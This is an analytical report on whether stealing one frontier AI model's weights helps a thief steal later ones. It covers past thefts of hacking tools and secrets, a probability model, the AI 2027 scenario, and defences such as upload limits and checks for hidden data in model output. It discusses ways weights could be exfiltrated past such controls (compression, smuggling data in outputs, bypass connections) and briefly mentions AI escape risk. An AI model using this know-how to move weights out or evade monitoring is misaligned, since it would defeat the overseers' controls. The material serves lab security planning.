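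|---|---|---|---|
| None | Over 99.9% | 99.3% | Under 1 point |
| 3,000 runs, everything fixed | 38% | 22% | 16 points |

A badly defended lab would lose its model to an attacker with or without the stolen copy, so the copy hardly matters. Once the lab has removed most of its flaws, the attacker's skill starts to matter, and the copy adds 16 points. The lab is far safer overall, but a larger share of the remaining risk comes from the earlier theft. The difference would shrink again only if the lab kept searching, because even an attacker with the stolen copy would run out of flaws to find.

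## Earlier thefts of hacking tools and secrets

There is no public case of a thief using a stolen AI model against the lab that built it, so the nearest evidence comes from earlier thefts of hacking tools and secrets. A stolen hacking tool, such as an exploit for a flaw in Windows, works against anyone running the vulnerable software, while stolen secrets, such as passwords and encryption keys, work only against one organisation or its customers.

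### Stolen tools

In August 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers began publishing tools from the Equation Group, the name security companies use for hackers at the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency. According to Symantec's *Buckeye*, the Shadow Brokers first released samples, offered the rest to the highest bidder, and published more over the following months. CERT-EU (2019), the EU institutions' computer emergency team, dates the last large batch to 14 April 2017. That batch included EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Windows. All these releases may have come from a single theft, so they aren't evidence that one theft from the NSA led to another.

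Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw on 14 March, a month before the exploit became public. The timing suggests that someone, most likely the NSA, had warned the company. According to Symantec, many attackers rushed to use the published tools. But many computers still lacked the fix on 12 May, when a program called WannaCry began locking people's files and demanding a ransom. Fortune (2017) reported that WannaCry used EternalBlue and spread to at least 150 countries. Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* listed hospitals, businesses, governments and home users among the victims.

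NotPetya, a destructive attack the following month, also used the leaked tools. *FireEye Hacked* (Schneier, 2020) quotes press reporting that North Korea and Russia used the NSA's tools in attacks that cost more than $10 billion in total. There is no public evidence that anyone used the tools to break into the NSA.

A Chinese espionage group that Symantec calls Buckeye had some of the same tools before the Shadow Brokers published anything. It is first known to have used them on 31 March 2016, against a target in Hong Kong, and an hour later it attacked an educational institution in Belgium. Later attacks with the tools hit organisations in Luxembourg, the Philippines and Vietnam. Symantec told CBS News that the attackers did not appear to have used the tools on targets in the United States.

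Buckeye may have rebuilt the tools from network traffic, perhaps recorded during an attack by the NSA, rather than stealing them. This explanation best fits Symantec's evidence, and it would make the case closer to distilling a model than to stealing its weights.

Buckeye also combined the NSA's method with a zero-day of its own, and within six months it had a version that worked on more kinds of Windows computers. Someone was still using the tools in September 2018, ten months after US prosecutors indicted three alleged members of the group. The newest version Symantec found dated from March 2019, eleven days after Microsoft patched the zero-day.

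The third theft had no known victims other than the owner. In December 2020 the security company FireEye announced that a state-sponsored attacker had stolen the tools its staff used to test customers' defences. FireEye did not know whether the attacker planned to use the tools or publish them, so it released free countermeasures that let other companies' products detect the tools, and a list of the flaws to patch (FireEye, 2020). There were more than 300 countermeasures, according to CRN's *FireEye Hacked By Nation-State Group Seeking Government Info*. In February 2021 FireEye's chief executive told the House Oversight Committee that the company had still seen no evidence that anyone had used the tools.

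The countermeasures may have helped, but the tools probably weren't much use to such a skilled attacker anyway. They contained no zero-days, and many were already public. Using one after FireEye's announcement would also have carried a high risk of getting caught.

The break-in may have left the attacker worse off. While investigating how the intruder got in, FireEye took apart the SolarWinds software on one of its servers and found the tampered updates that the Russian hackers had relied on in the SolarWinds operation. A thief that steals from an alert victim can lose more access than it gains, which is one way the compounding effect, d, can be negative.

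### Stolen secrets

RSA, an American security company, sells SecurID tokens, small devices that display a constantly changing code. Employees enter the code with a password to log in. On 17 March 2011, RSA told customers that attackers had taken information about SecurID. The company was confident that the information would not allow a successful direct attack on a customer, but warned that attackers could use it to weaken SecurID as part of a broader attack.

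Eleven weeks later RSA confirmed that an attacker had used the stolen information as one element of an attempted attack on the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, according to a company letter quoted in ITPro's *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks* (2011). RSA offered to replace some customers' tokens, and Lockheed Martin alone replaced 45,000. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the clean-up cost RSA's parent company, EMC, $66 million in one quarter.

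In *Written Testimony* to Congress that October, RSA's chairman, Coviello (2011), said the company knew of only one attack that had used the stolen information, and that the target had reported it as unsuccessful. Pixel Envy's *Inside the 2011 RSA Breach* discusses a later WIRED investigation in which some former RSA executives disputed even that case, doubting that anyone had used the stolen data against defence contractors. RSA's confirmation at the time seems more reliable, since the company had strong commercial reasons not to admit that the data had been used. If it was right, the attackers went through RSA, a supplier, to reach someone else.

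The thefts from LastPass, which stores customers' passwords in encrypted vaults, are the clearest public case of one theft helping with another from the same company. On 11 August 2022 an alert led the company to an intruder who was using a developer's laptop to get into its development systems. The intruder copied 14 of about 200 code repositories. According to the *Penalty Notice* (2025) from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, the copied repositories included an encrypted key to the backups of LastPass's customer database.

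To open the backups with that key, an attacker also needed a second key to decrypt it and a third to get into the cloud storage. LastPass destroyed and rebuilt the development environment and replaced the secrets that the intruder could read. It also replaced the cloud storage keys between 16 and 18 August. It believed the encrypted key was still safe, because only four senior engineers had the key to decrypt it.

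But an intruder had already broken into the home computer of one of those four engineers on 12 August, the day after the alert, through an out-of-date media program. The intruder captured the master password to the engineer's LastPass vault, which held both of the missing keys. The intruder returned to the vault on 19, 20 and 22 August, after LastPass had finished replacing the storage keys, and by 22 September had copied the backups, including the personal data of about 1.6 million British customers. Cloud alerts in October did not reach LastPass's security team for 18 days, because staff were confused about who was responsible for them.

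LastPass's chief executive wrote in *Security Incident Update and Recommended Actions* (Toubba, 2023) that the company had declared the first incident closed before learning that the attacker had used information from it to choose targets and start the second. The ICO says it has no evidence confirming that the same attacker was behind both incidents. If there were two attackers, the first must have passed the material on.

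The harm may have continued for much longer. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that US federal agents had traced a $150 million cryptocurrency theft in January 2024 to the LastPass breach. The thieves had reportedly worked out the master passwords of stolen vaults. The ICO found no evidence in its investigation that anyone had read the vaults' encrypted contents, which is hard to reconcile with that report.

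Microsoft's case involved Midnight Blizzard, the Russian hacking group probably behind the campaign by Russian speakers that Anthropic disrupted in 2026. Microsoft detected the group in its corporate email on 12 January 2024. Microsoft (2024) disclosed that by March the group was using information from the stolen emails to gain or attempt further access, and had reached some of the company's source code and internal systems. Some emails contained secrets that customers had shared with Microsoft, so the company contacted those customers. It had found no evidence that the group had broken into the systems Microsoft hosts for customers.

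The American government was one of those customers. *ED 24-02* (2024), an emergency directive from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, ordered affected federal agencies to reset exposed credentials and work out what the stolen emails contained.

Some of the second wave of attacks did not depend on the stolen emails. Microsoft said that parts of the campaign, such as password spraying (trying common passwords on many accounts), had grown as much as tenfold between January and February. Password spraying doesn't require any stolen information. The increase shows how determined the group was, so it would probably have kept attacking Microsoft even if the first theft had gained it nothing.

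### Whom the stolen material hit

| What the attacker obtained | First known use | Known targets | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA exploits, published by the Shadow Brokers | Before WannaCry, which came four weeks after the last large release | Computer users in at least 150 countries | Microsoft patched the flaw before the release |
| NSA-linked tools, used by Buckeye | 31 March 2016; nobody knows when the group got them | Organisations in Asia and Europe | None known before the Shadow Brokers' releases |
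| FireEye's testing tools | None by February 2021 | None | FireEye released over 300 countermeasures |
| RSA's SecurID information | Within 11 weeks of RSA's announcement | Lockheed Martin, a customer | RSA warned customers and replaced tokens |
| LastPass's code and keys | Within about a week of the first alert | LastPass, then possibly its customers | LastPass rebuilt systems and replaced some keys |
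| Microsoft's emails | Within two months of detection | Microsoft and its customers | Microsoft warned customers and tightened security |

All three thefts of secrets led to attacks on the owner or its customers. None of the three thefts of tools led to a known attack on the owner, and the known victims were mostly outsiders. If three of the six thefts led to attacks on the owner or its customers, and the kind of material made no difference, the chance that those three would all be thefts of secrets is 1 in 20. That would be moderate evidence that the kind of material matters if the cases were a random sample, but they are famous cases, and two involve the same agency's tools.

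A better reason to believe the pattern is that secrets and tools work on different targets. The key to LastPass's backups opens nothing else. EternalBlue worked on any unpatched Windows computer it could reach, so the NSA was one of a huge number of possible targets, and the NSA had known about the flaw before anyone else involved. The attackers' aims also differed. Whoever wrote WannaCry wanted ransom payments, and hospitals were much easier to hit than an intelligence agency.

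The pattern is less helpful for estimating d, which concerns a second theft from the same owner. The attack on Lockheed Martin doesn't count as one, because Lockheed Martin was RSA's customer. Only LastPass and Microsoft suffered further intrusions themselves. At Microsoft, it is hard to tell how much the emails helped the group and how much its persistence did. At LastPass, the second theft used a key taken in the first, although a thief who controlled a senior engineer's account might have found another way to get that key.

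### How a stolen model compares

A stolen model is mostly like a stolen hacking tool. Thieves can use it against any organisation whose flaws it can find, so a spy agency might target foreign ministries and never the lab that built it. If the history of stolen tools is a guide, most victims would have no connection with the lab.

These cases are weaker evidence of what the original thief would do next. The people who used EternalBlue in WannaCry had downloaded it and had no obvious interest in the NSA's next exploit. Someone who steals a lab's weights has already shown an interest in that lab's models, and the lab will have a better one within months. The FireEye theft may be the closest match, because a state took the tools directly from the company that built them. But those tools were too ordinary to show whether the thief would have used a powerful one to steal from FireEye again.

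A stolen model can also resemble a stolen secret, because it may have absorbed details of the lab's systems. The thief may also have taken passwords or network maps along with the weights. The LastPass theft is a better guide to these risks. LastPass staff responded to the first theft within a day and replaced most of the important secrets, but they misjudged the risk from one encrypted key. A lab whose weights were stolen could easily make a similar mistake about something else the thief copied.

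The biggest difference from earlier tools is that a model finds new flaws. Once Microsoft had written its fix, any computer that installed it was safe from EternalBlue. FireEye could list every flaw its stolen tools relied on. A lab can't write such a list for a stolen model, because nobody knows yet which flaws it will find. Patching known flaws makes attacks with the model harder, but it can still find others.

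Countermeasures like FireEye's would also be less effective. They recognise a tool by features of its code or behaviour, and a model can rebuild its malware to avoid detection, as the Russian-speaking group's AI agents have already done.

A newer model can overtake a stolen one, whereas EternalBlue's value didn't depend on whether someone else had a better exploit. It kept working on any computer without the fix, which is why the tools Buckeye used were still appearing in attacks 18 months after Microsoft had patched one of the two flaws they relied on. A stolen model can stay just as dangerous to an unpatched computer, but the thief's advantage ends once open-weight models catch up, and perhaps earlier against a lab that defends itself with a newer model.

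A low d can go with a high risk of theft. Suppose a thief published a lab's weights, as the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's exploits. Every attacker could then use the model against the lab, so the lab would be in more danger than if the thief had kept the copy secret. But the thief would lose its advantage over other attackers, and d would be close to zero for any one attacker, because an attacker without a stolen copy could download the same model for free.

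WannaCry also suggests that defenders would have little time. It spread four weeks after the exploit became public and two months after the fix was released. Fewer people could use a published frontier model straight away, because it would need expensive chips and EternalBlue did not. But defenders would not already have a fix for the flaws the model found, as they did for EternalBlue.

### The cases nobody hears about

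The six cases are not a fair sample of thefts, because most intrusions are much harder to notice than WannaCry, which showed its victims a ransom demand. Symantec's Eric Chien told CBS News that Buckeye had used the NSA's tools for two years without anyone noticing. RSA detected its intruders while the attack was under way, but Coviello cited a 2011 study by the telecoms company Verizon, which found that in 86% of cases the victim learned of the breach from an outsider, such as the police or a customer.

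Secrecy distorts the comparison between thefts of tools and thefts of secrets. RSA, LastPass and Microsoft had customers to warn, and LastPass also had to answer to a regulator. An intelligence agency that found a rival using the agency's own stolen exploit against it would have good reason to say nothing, and so would the rival. The public is therefore least likely to hear about the kind of case missing from the record, in which a stolen tool is used against its owner.

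Publicity biases the record in the other direction. Attackers routinely steal passwords and code, and thefts that lead nowhere rarely attract reporters or a congressional hearing. The FireEye theft is an exception, mainly because the company announced it and because of what its investigation later found.

In a made-up example, hackers steal secrets from 100 companies and break into 10 of them a second time. If the public hears about 8 of those 10 but only 9 of the other 90, then 8 of the 17 public cases, or 47%, will include a second break-in, although the true rate is 10%.

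Even the true rate would not equal d, because some of those second break-ins would have happened without the first. Measuring d would require comparing similar companies, with and without an earlier theft, that face similarly skilled attackers, and no public data set allows this.

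## How strongly one theft raises the chance of the next

Even without data to measure the compounding effect, d, a simple model can show how much its size matters. The model uses invented numbers for illustration and does not come from a published study. Evidence on hacking, defence and detection gives some idea of which values of d are believable.

### A model of repeat theft

Suppose one attacker tries to steal each generation of a lab's models in turn. Let p be the attacker's chance of stealing a generation if it doesn't have the previous one, and q its chance if it does, so d = q − p.

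If the attacker has a chance s of stealing one generation, its chance of stealing the next is:

s × q + (1 − s) × p = p + d × s

So a change in the chance of one theft changes the chance of the next by d times as much. Suppose the lab stops a theft that would otherwise have succeeded. That prevents one theft straight away. The attacker's chance against the next generation is then p instead of q, which prevents another d thefts on average. The generation after that benefits by d times d, and so on. In all, preventing one theft prevents this many:

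1 + d + d² + d³ + …

As the number of generations grows, the total approaches 1/(1 − d).

The table works this out for four generations and p = 0.2.

| q | d | Chance of theft, generations 1 to 4 | Expected thefts | Thefts saved by preventing the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 20%, 18%, 18%, 18% | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 20%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 0.80 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 20%, 28%, 31%, 32% | 1.12 | 1.62 |
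| 0.9 | 0.7 | 20%, 34%, 44%, 51% | 1.48 | 2.53 |

With q = 0.6, the attacker steals 1.12 models on average, compared with 0.80 if having one model made no difference to stealing the next. Preventing a first-generation theft reduces expected thefts by 1.62 in total. With q = 0.1, the lab reacts so strongly to a theft that the attacker does worse afterwards, and expected thefts fall to 0.74. Preventing the first theft is still worthwhile, but it reduces expected thefts by slightly less than one because the lab never gets the warning.

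The chance that the attacker steals at least one of the four models is 59% in every row, because q has no effect until after the first theft. A higher q raises the average number of models a successful attacker steals, from 1.4 when q is 0.2 to 1.9 when q is 0.6 and 2.5 when q is 0.9.

If q is 0.9, a lab that fails to prevent one theft could lose nearly every model it trains for years. The thief would steal ten models in a row on average, counting the first, compared with two or three if q is 0.6.

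q seems unlikely to get that high from a starting point of 0.2. A second theft has six stages: choosing a route, getting in, moving through the network, staying unnoticed, reaching the weights and getting them out. If the stages were independent and equally hard, an attacker with a 20% chance overall would have a 76% chance at each. Reaching 90% overall would require 98% at each. But a stolen model helps a lot with only the first three stages. Even if it made all three certain, the overall chance would rise only to 45%, because the attacker would still have to avoid the security team, reach the weights and move a very large file out.

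The stages of a real theft aren't equally hard. A model that gets attackers in therefore raises their chance of success by more than calculated here if most attackers fail at that stage, and by less if most fail at getting the file out.

Since q can't exceed 1, d can't exceed 1 − p. A state with a 70% chance of stealing each model unaided can gain at most 30 percentage points from a stolen copy, however good the copy is. This limit is lowest for the attackers most likely to commit the first theft.

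In the model, the chance of a theft depends only on whether the previous generation was stolen. But a lab that tightens its security after a theft will probably keep it tight, and a well-hidden way into a supplier could last for several generations. The model also treats every theft as equally harmful. If each generation did twice as much harm in a thief's hands as the one before, then with d = 0.4, preventing the first theft would prevent almost three times the harm of that theft alone.

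### What raises and lowers d

The more a stolen model improves on the thief's best alternative, the higher d is, so d is highest for attackers with few skilled hackers and for models that the lab hasn't released. It can also be higher when the lab's suppliers have never used a frontier model to search their software for vulnerabilities, because the thief can use the stolen copy to attack them instead of the lab.

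The thief may also take other things that would help with another theft. Lohn told a commission that advises the US Congress on China that AI companies are more tempting targets because they hold a backlog of thousands of newly found vulnerabilities (*Andrew Lohn Testimony*, 2026). A thief who copied that list along with the weights could start using the flaws immediately, and some may be in software that the lab runs.

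Lohn also argued that China had little reason to steal AI models until recently. That changed when the models started to give a tactical advantage in hacking, and when Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release, which meant China would have to steal it to learn what it can do. This gives reason to expect more thefts, but not necessarily a larger d, because a stronger motive raises both p and q, and d changes only if one rises more than the other.

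The alarm effect lowers d, but only if the lab discovers the theft. The lab can then tighten its security and ask the government for help, which makes the next theft harder.

Suppose q is 0.6 when the lab doesn't notice the first theft and 0.1 when it does, with p still 0.2. If the lab has an even chance of noticing, q averages 0.35 and d is 0.15. The lab would have to notice 80% of thefts to bring d to zero. So even if noticing a theft makes the next one much less likely, that may not be enough to cancel the help from the copy if the lab often fails to notice.

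Rapid progress also lowers d, because the lab soon defends itself with a better model than the thief's and free models catch up with the stolen one. The thief may also lose interest in stealing again if the first model improves its own research enough to close most of the gap with the lab, since the next theft would then bring a smaller reward for the same risk.

### Why a series of thefts would not prove compounding

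Because a strong attacker can steal repeatedly without help from earlier copies, thefts can appear to compound even when d is zero.

In a hypothetical group of 200 labs, half face a strong attacker with a 60% chance of stealing any given model, and half face a weak attacker with a 10% chance. Holding a stolen model doesn't change either attacker's chance of stealing another, so d is zero for everyone.

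| Labs | First model stolen | Second model also stolen | First model not stolen | Second model stolen anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with a strong attacker | 60 | 36 | 40 | 24 |
| 100 with a weak attacker | 10 | 1 | 90 | 9 |
| All 200 | 70 | 37 | 130 | 33 |

Of the 70 labs that lost their first model, 53% also lost their second, compared with 25% of the other 130. An analyst who had these totals but didn't know which attacker each lab faced could easily mistake the 27-point gap for d. The gap exists only because a lab that lost its first model probably has a strong attacker. Differences between the labs' defences would have the same effect, since a lab with one serious weakness can lose both models through it.

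Better evidence would come from how the second theft happened. If investigators found that the thief had used the stolen model to find the flaw they broke in through, and that free models given the same software kept missing that flaw, the case for compounding would be fairly strong. A lab could also test this by hiring two equally good teams to attack a copy of its network, giving one team its latest model without safeguards and the other the best open-weight model.

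### The single theft in *AI 2027*

The fullest public debate about repeat theft concerns *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 about a race between a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. The thefts and responses in it are predictions. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario, credits the content to Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean.

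In the story, Chinese intelligence agencies plan in mid-2026 to steal OpenBrain's weights. Their hackers believe they can succeed with help from spies, but "perhaps only once", because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. China's leaders therefore have to choose between taking the current model, Agent-1, and waiting for a better one while OpenBrain's defences improve.

In *AI 2027*, China waits until February 2027 to steal Agent-2, with an insider's help. An AI system that monitors network traffic detects the transfer, OpenBrain tells the White House, and military and intelligence staff join the company's security team. Russia also tries to steal the model but fails because it started too late and placed its spies badly. By May, American officials are satisfied that the weights are well protected, although a spy keeps passing research secrets to Beijing until August. China doesn't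 steal Agent-3 or Agent-4. China also steals Agent-2 in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, another scenario from the AI Futures Project.

The Chinese planners expect the first theft to make a second one harder, so in their reasoning d is negative. They therefore have a reason to leave early generations alone and save their one chance for a more valuable model. A thief who expected a stolen copy to help with the next theft would instead steal early and as quietly as possible.

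Dean (2025) predicts in *Security Forecast* that the scenario's theft would push OpenBrain from RAND's third security level to its fourth, and that getting from the third to the fifth would take about 12 months even as a top government priority. Dean defines each level slightly more strictly than RAND does. To reach level 4, for example, a company must have a 95% chance of stopping the matching class of attacker from stealing the weights in under two months.

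The forecast put OpenBrain at 3.3 on this scale in December 2026, two months before the theft.

A reader commenting on the scenario thought it naive to assume that China could steal the weights only once or twice. Dean replied under the username romeo, and the same reply is in that account's comment history. Dean agreed it was "very plausible" that China would go on to steal Agent-3 or Agent-4, and called the choice a toss-up. Two considerations settled it:

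- OpenBrain and the US government could quickly and cheaply make another theft harder and slower to prepare.
- China was only two or three months behind throughout 2027, so a second theft would gain it too little to justify the higher cost.

The authors therefore chose a single theft from two roughly equal possibilities and were not confidently predicting it. Lifland made a similar point about the whole scenario in a podcast interview, *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026). The group tried to make the story as plausible as its level of detail allowed, knowing that many details were individually unlikely. Lifland also noted that a story that always takes the most likely next step has too few surprising events.

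That problem may apply to the thefts. If there is a 50% chance that China steals at least one of two later models, and the two thefts are equally likely and independent, the chance of each theft is about 29%. A writer who considered the models one at a time would leave out both thefts, because each model is more likely not to be stolen.

### Upload limits

The scenario relies on upload limits to quickly make another theft harder. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had proposed them in 2024. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* explains that a model's weights are far larger than most files people try to protect, such as emails or source code, so a lab can slow a thief by capping how much data may leave the data centre. A thief can get a stolen password out under almost any cap, but getting the weights out might take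 months.

Agent-3 is about 10 terabytes, and OpenBrain closes many of the fast connections out of its data centres so that a theft like the first would take more than three months. A more determined operation could still succeed, but American intelligence agencies are confident they would see China preparing for it.

An upload limit is only practical if the lab's normal traffic fits under it. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* called this a core assumption of the method. The commenter thought it reasonably likely that the total data a lab's most capable model sends to customers is similar in size to the model's weights. If customers received a thousand times more data than that, a limit high enough to serve them would hardly slow a thief.

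Greenblatt, who commented on *AI 2027* before publication but did not write it, also replied to the reader. Greenblatt guessed that China would steal from OpenBrain again. It would get at least the results of Agent-3's or Agent-4's later stage of training, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and probably the full weights too. Greenblatt thought a single theft was plausible but less likely.

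Greenblatt had become less optimistic about upload limits because labs were moving towards smaller models with more of this later training, and because a thief might compress the weights further than people had expected. If an upload limit is set so that a 10-terabyte model would take three months to steal, it allows about 3.3 terabytes out a month. If the next model were half that size and the thief could halve it again, the transfer would take about three weeks. Dean's forecast allows for some shrinkage, from 10 terabytes in April 2027 to 5 in December, and tightens the assumed limit to match. The disagreement is over how much further the size could fall.

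One theft may also make the next easier in a way unrelated to hacking. Labs sometimes build a new model by training an old one further, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. A thief who already had the old model might need to take only what had changed, and a limit based on the size of the whole file would then be too loose. It is unclear how much less the thief would have to take, since further training can change a large share of the model's weights by small amounts.

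Later proposals try to tighten the limits. *Text compression can help secure model weights* suggests compressing the text that a lab sends out, so that the lab could set a lower cap without cutting off customers. The paper also argues that slow connections give a lab more time to respond. Even if a hostile state seized a data centre, the owner might be able to recover the chips before the weights got out.

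Another approach is to check the model's output for hidden data. According to *How would you steal model weights out of a datacenter without getting caught?*, such checks could limit the data a thief smuggles out this way to about 0.5% of the theoretical maximum, while wrongly flagging about 0.01% of honest output. A leak that would have taken one month would take more than 16 years. The checks would not stop a thief who found a connection that bypassed them.

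All these measures make both a first and a second theft harder, so a lab that adopted them early would lower both p and q. They contribute to the alarm effect only if the lab waits until after a theft to adopt them.

Dean and Greenblatt disagree mostly about how easy it would be to steal Agent-3. If models are small and easy to compress, China could steal Agent-3 whether or not it had already stolen Agent-2. A second theft would then be likely even if d were zero. Neither of them estimated China's chance of stealing Agent-3 if the theft of Agent-2 had failed, so nobody can calculate d from their forecasts.

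### What security professionals expected

Dean based some of the forecast on two anonymous polls of people attending AI security workshops. The first, in November 2024, had 27 responses, and the second, in January 2025, had ten participants.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Will a state most likely steal frontier weights from a US company before 2030? | 21 of 27 agreed (78%), 2 disagreed |
| If AI security became the US government's top defence priority, with over $100 billion to spend, would SL5 take less than six months? | 6 of 27 agreed, 15 disagreed |
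| If a state steals frontier weights from the US in 2027, will the US government find out within a month? | 46.9% chance on average |
| If the government learns that China has stolen a strong hacking model, will it step in urgently to reach SL5 within six months? | 32.8% chance on average |
| Would a US government project with 200 top researchers include at least one foreign spy or coerced person? | 51% chance on average |

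These groups are small, and people who attend a workshop on AI security are probably more worried about theft than most. They also answered before frontier models became good at hacking or at spotting intruders. But their answers are the only published estimates of how likely the alarm is to work.

These estimates give little support to the scenario's fast response. Multiplying 46.9% by 32.8% gives about a 15% chance that the government finds out within a month and then urgently pushes security up to SL5. The scenario assumes rapid AI progress and close government attention, so Dean raised the chance of detection and had the government find out within four weeks. Because the odds of urgent action were low, the scenario allows 12 months to reach SL5 instead of six.

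A lab may detect a theft without waiting for the government, and it can make a second one harder within days or weeks by limiting uploads and changing passwords. But most participants thought SL5, the strongest protection, would take more than six months even with enormous spending. Anthropic released several leading models in the six months after April 2026, so at that pace the thief would have several more chances before SL5 was in place.

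If there is still a 50% chance of a spy after the government has screened 200 researchers, an attacker may have a way in that doesn't depend on its stolen model. A spy raises both p and q. The alarm effect could also be weaker than it looks, because replacing every password doesn't remove a spy who is authorized to receive the new ones.

### The stolen model's hacking skill

Dean and Greenblatt hardly discuss the main idea behind compounding, which is that China could use Agent-2 to break into OpenBrain again. Their exchange covers the government's response, the size of the weights, distillation and China's motives. In the scenario, the theft matters because it makes the race closer. DeepCent hurries to get Agent-2 running so it can speed up Chinese AI research.

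This gap is surprising because the scenario describes Agent-2 as a powerful hacking tool. American officials are told that it is only a little worse than the best human hackers, and that thousands of copies could search for and exploit flaws faster than defenders could respond. China has the same model within weeks.

Dean forecast how good each side's models would be at hacking, but used the numbers mainly to estimate sabotage and the risk of an AI escaping from its developers. The forecast measures skill by "hacking horizon", the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. Task length is the time a team of five top professionals takes to do the task.

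| Date | OpenBrain's best model | DeepCent's best model | OpenBrain's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 5 hours | 2 hours | 2.5 times |
| April 2027 | 24 hours | 10 hours | 2.4 times |
| August 2027 | 400 hours | 100 hours | 4 times |
| December 2027 | 200,000 hours | 4,000 hours | 50 times |

The theft happens between the first two dates. DeepCent's horizon grows fivefold over those four months, but OpenBrain's grows by roughly the same factor, and Dean doesn't estimate what DeepCent's would have been without Agent-2. By December 2027, OpenBrain's best model can handle tasks 50 times longer than DeepCent's can, although DeepCent has had ten months to build on what it stole. This suggests that if AI progress were that fast, the stolen model would help DeepCent compete with OpenBrain for a few months at most.

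Dean also wrote that the scenario had under-explored sabotage between the two countries, and that the story could change a great deal if attackers had the advantage. If the stolen copies of Agent-2 were much better at finding ways into OpenBrain than OpenBrain's own copies were at closing them, a second theft would also be more likely than either commenter suggested, partly because of the first.

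### A rough value for d

The six stages and the polls can be combined into a rough estimate, again starting with p = 0.2 and a 76% chance of success at each stage. The estimate assumes that a lab that notices the first theft responds well enough to cut the chance of a second to 0.1. If the lab doesn't notice, the stolen copy is assumed to remove either half or all of the attacker's failures in the first three stages.

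| Help from the copy | q if the lab doesn't notice | Average q with 47% detection | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes half the failures in three stages | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Removes all the failures in three stages | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

On these assumptions, an unnoticed theft raises the chance of the next by 11 to 25 percentage points, and one that the lab notices lowers it by 10. On average, the two effects nearly cancel out. If the alarm leads to a serious response only 15% of the time, as the polls imply for an urgent move to SL5, d rises to between 0.08 and 0.19.

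The value of d also depends on the attacker. For a state that starts with p = 0.5, with 47% detection and a response that again halves its chance, d is between −0.07 and −0.01. Such a state is a much greater threat to the lab, but having the previous model changes its chances very little. A moderately capable attacker could use the copy in place of hackers it doesn't have, and if a lack of skill had kept that attacker out, d could be well above the figures in the table.

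For an attacker of moderate strength, a reasonable guess for q is therefore between 0 and 0.2. If q is 0.2, preventing a first theft would avert about 1.25 thefts over four generations, compared with 1.62 if q is 0.6. The guess depends most on whether the lab notices the first theft and acts on it, and less on whether the stolen copy is a good hacker or a perfect one.

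## Protecting early generations and preparing for a theft

If holding one model helps a thief steal the next, a lab has an extra reason to protect the earlier one. That reason doesn't apply to every model. A chatbot from 2023 would be no help to anyone breaking into a lab in 2026, so guarding its weights for this purpose would waste money. The lab needs to work out at what point its models become useful for such a theft.

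### A test for the first generation

Under the definition of the compounding effect, d, the first generation to protect on these grounds is the first model whose weights would materially raise an attacker's chance of breaking into the lab or one of its suppliers, compared with the attacker's best alternative at the time.

The comparison rules out models that hack well but no better than free ones. For example, anyone could download GLM-5.3 by August 2026, so stealing the weaker Claude Opus 4.6 that month would have given a thief almost no extra help with a second break-in.

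The test should include suppliers because a model that fails to break into the lab's own systems might still break into a supplier that holds a copy of the weights.

"Materially" needs a numerical threshold, which is a matter of judgement. Ten percentage points seems reasonable because it is just below the 11 to 25 points estimated above for a theft that the lab doesn't notice. A lab could measure the gain by running its newest model and the best open-weight model against a copy of its network, without human teams. To have an 80% chance of telling a 30% success rate from a 20% one at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 290 attempts with each model. At $168 each, which is what GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed on Zero Energy, the 580 attempts would cost about $100,000.

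A lab could do that with few resources, but it would measure only what the models can do alone against one network. A state would pair the model with skilled people, and nobody can repeat a human hacking campaign hundreds of times. To assess the strongest attackers, the lab would have to rely on a few exercises and expert judgement.

The answer also depends on the attacker. For a criminal gang or a mid-level state, the first model to pass was probably Mythos Preview, in April 2026. It was the first to finish the cyber range The Last Ones, which the open-weight Kimi K3 rarely finished even three months later. For a leading spy agency, GPT-6 Astra is a likelier candidate, because it took over a hardened network that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Both answers could be wrong because neither range had active defenders, but if they are roughly right, the first generation worth protecting already exists.

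Protecting earlier generations of models adds little protection against later thefts. If a stolen copy raises the chance of the next theft by one percentage point, preventing 100 such thefts would avert about one further theft. A lab may still have other reasons to guard those models, such as the knowledge of biology they contain.

Models just below the line are an exception. Z.ai more than doubled its model's scores on exploitation tests through further training alone, and a thief with a competent training team might do the same with a stolen model. The lab should therefore give its model some of that training before testing it, and should protect any older model that shares a base with one that passes.

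### Why not wait for a more dangerous model?

A lab finds out how well a model can hack only after training it, when the weights can already be stolen. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, describes how quickly the assessment can change. Tests over the previous few days had found large gains in Astra's hacking ability, and the night before the announcement OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out the highest rating in its safety framework. It then paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its stricter security requirements. A thief who had copied the weights a week earlier would have faced weaker controls.

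The lab would be safer starting each new frontier model under the protection that the worst plausible test result would require, then relaxing it if the results are reassuring. Too much protection slows work for a few weeks, which is better than risking a permanent loss of control over the weights.

Waiting also exposes the later model. If a lab saves its best security for a model that could cause a catastrophe by itself, a thief can steal the previous generation first. Even a modest d then applies to the theft of the later model, which is the theft the lab most wants to prevent.

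### What the companies' own rules cover

OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as High or Critical once it becomes a serious concern. A model is rated Critical if, without human help, it can find and build working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems. It is also rated Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal.

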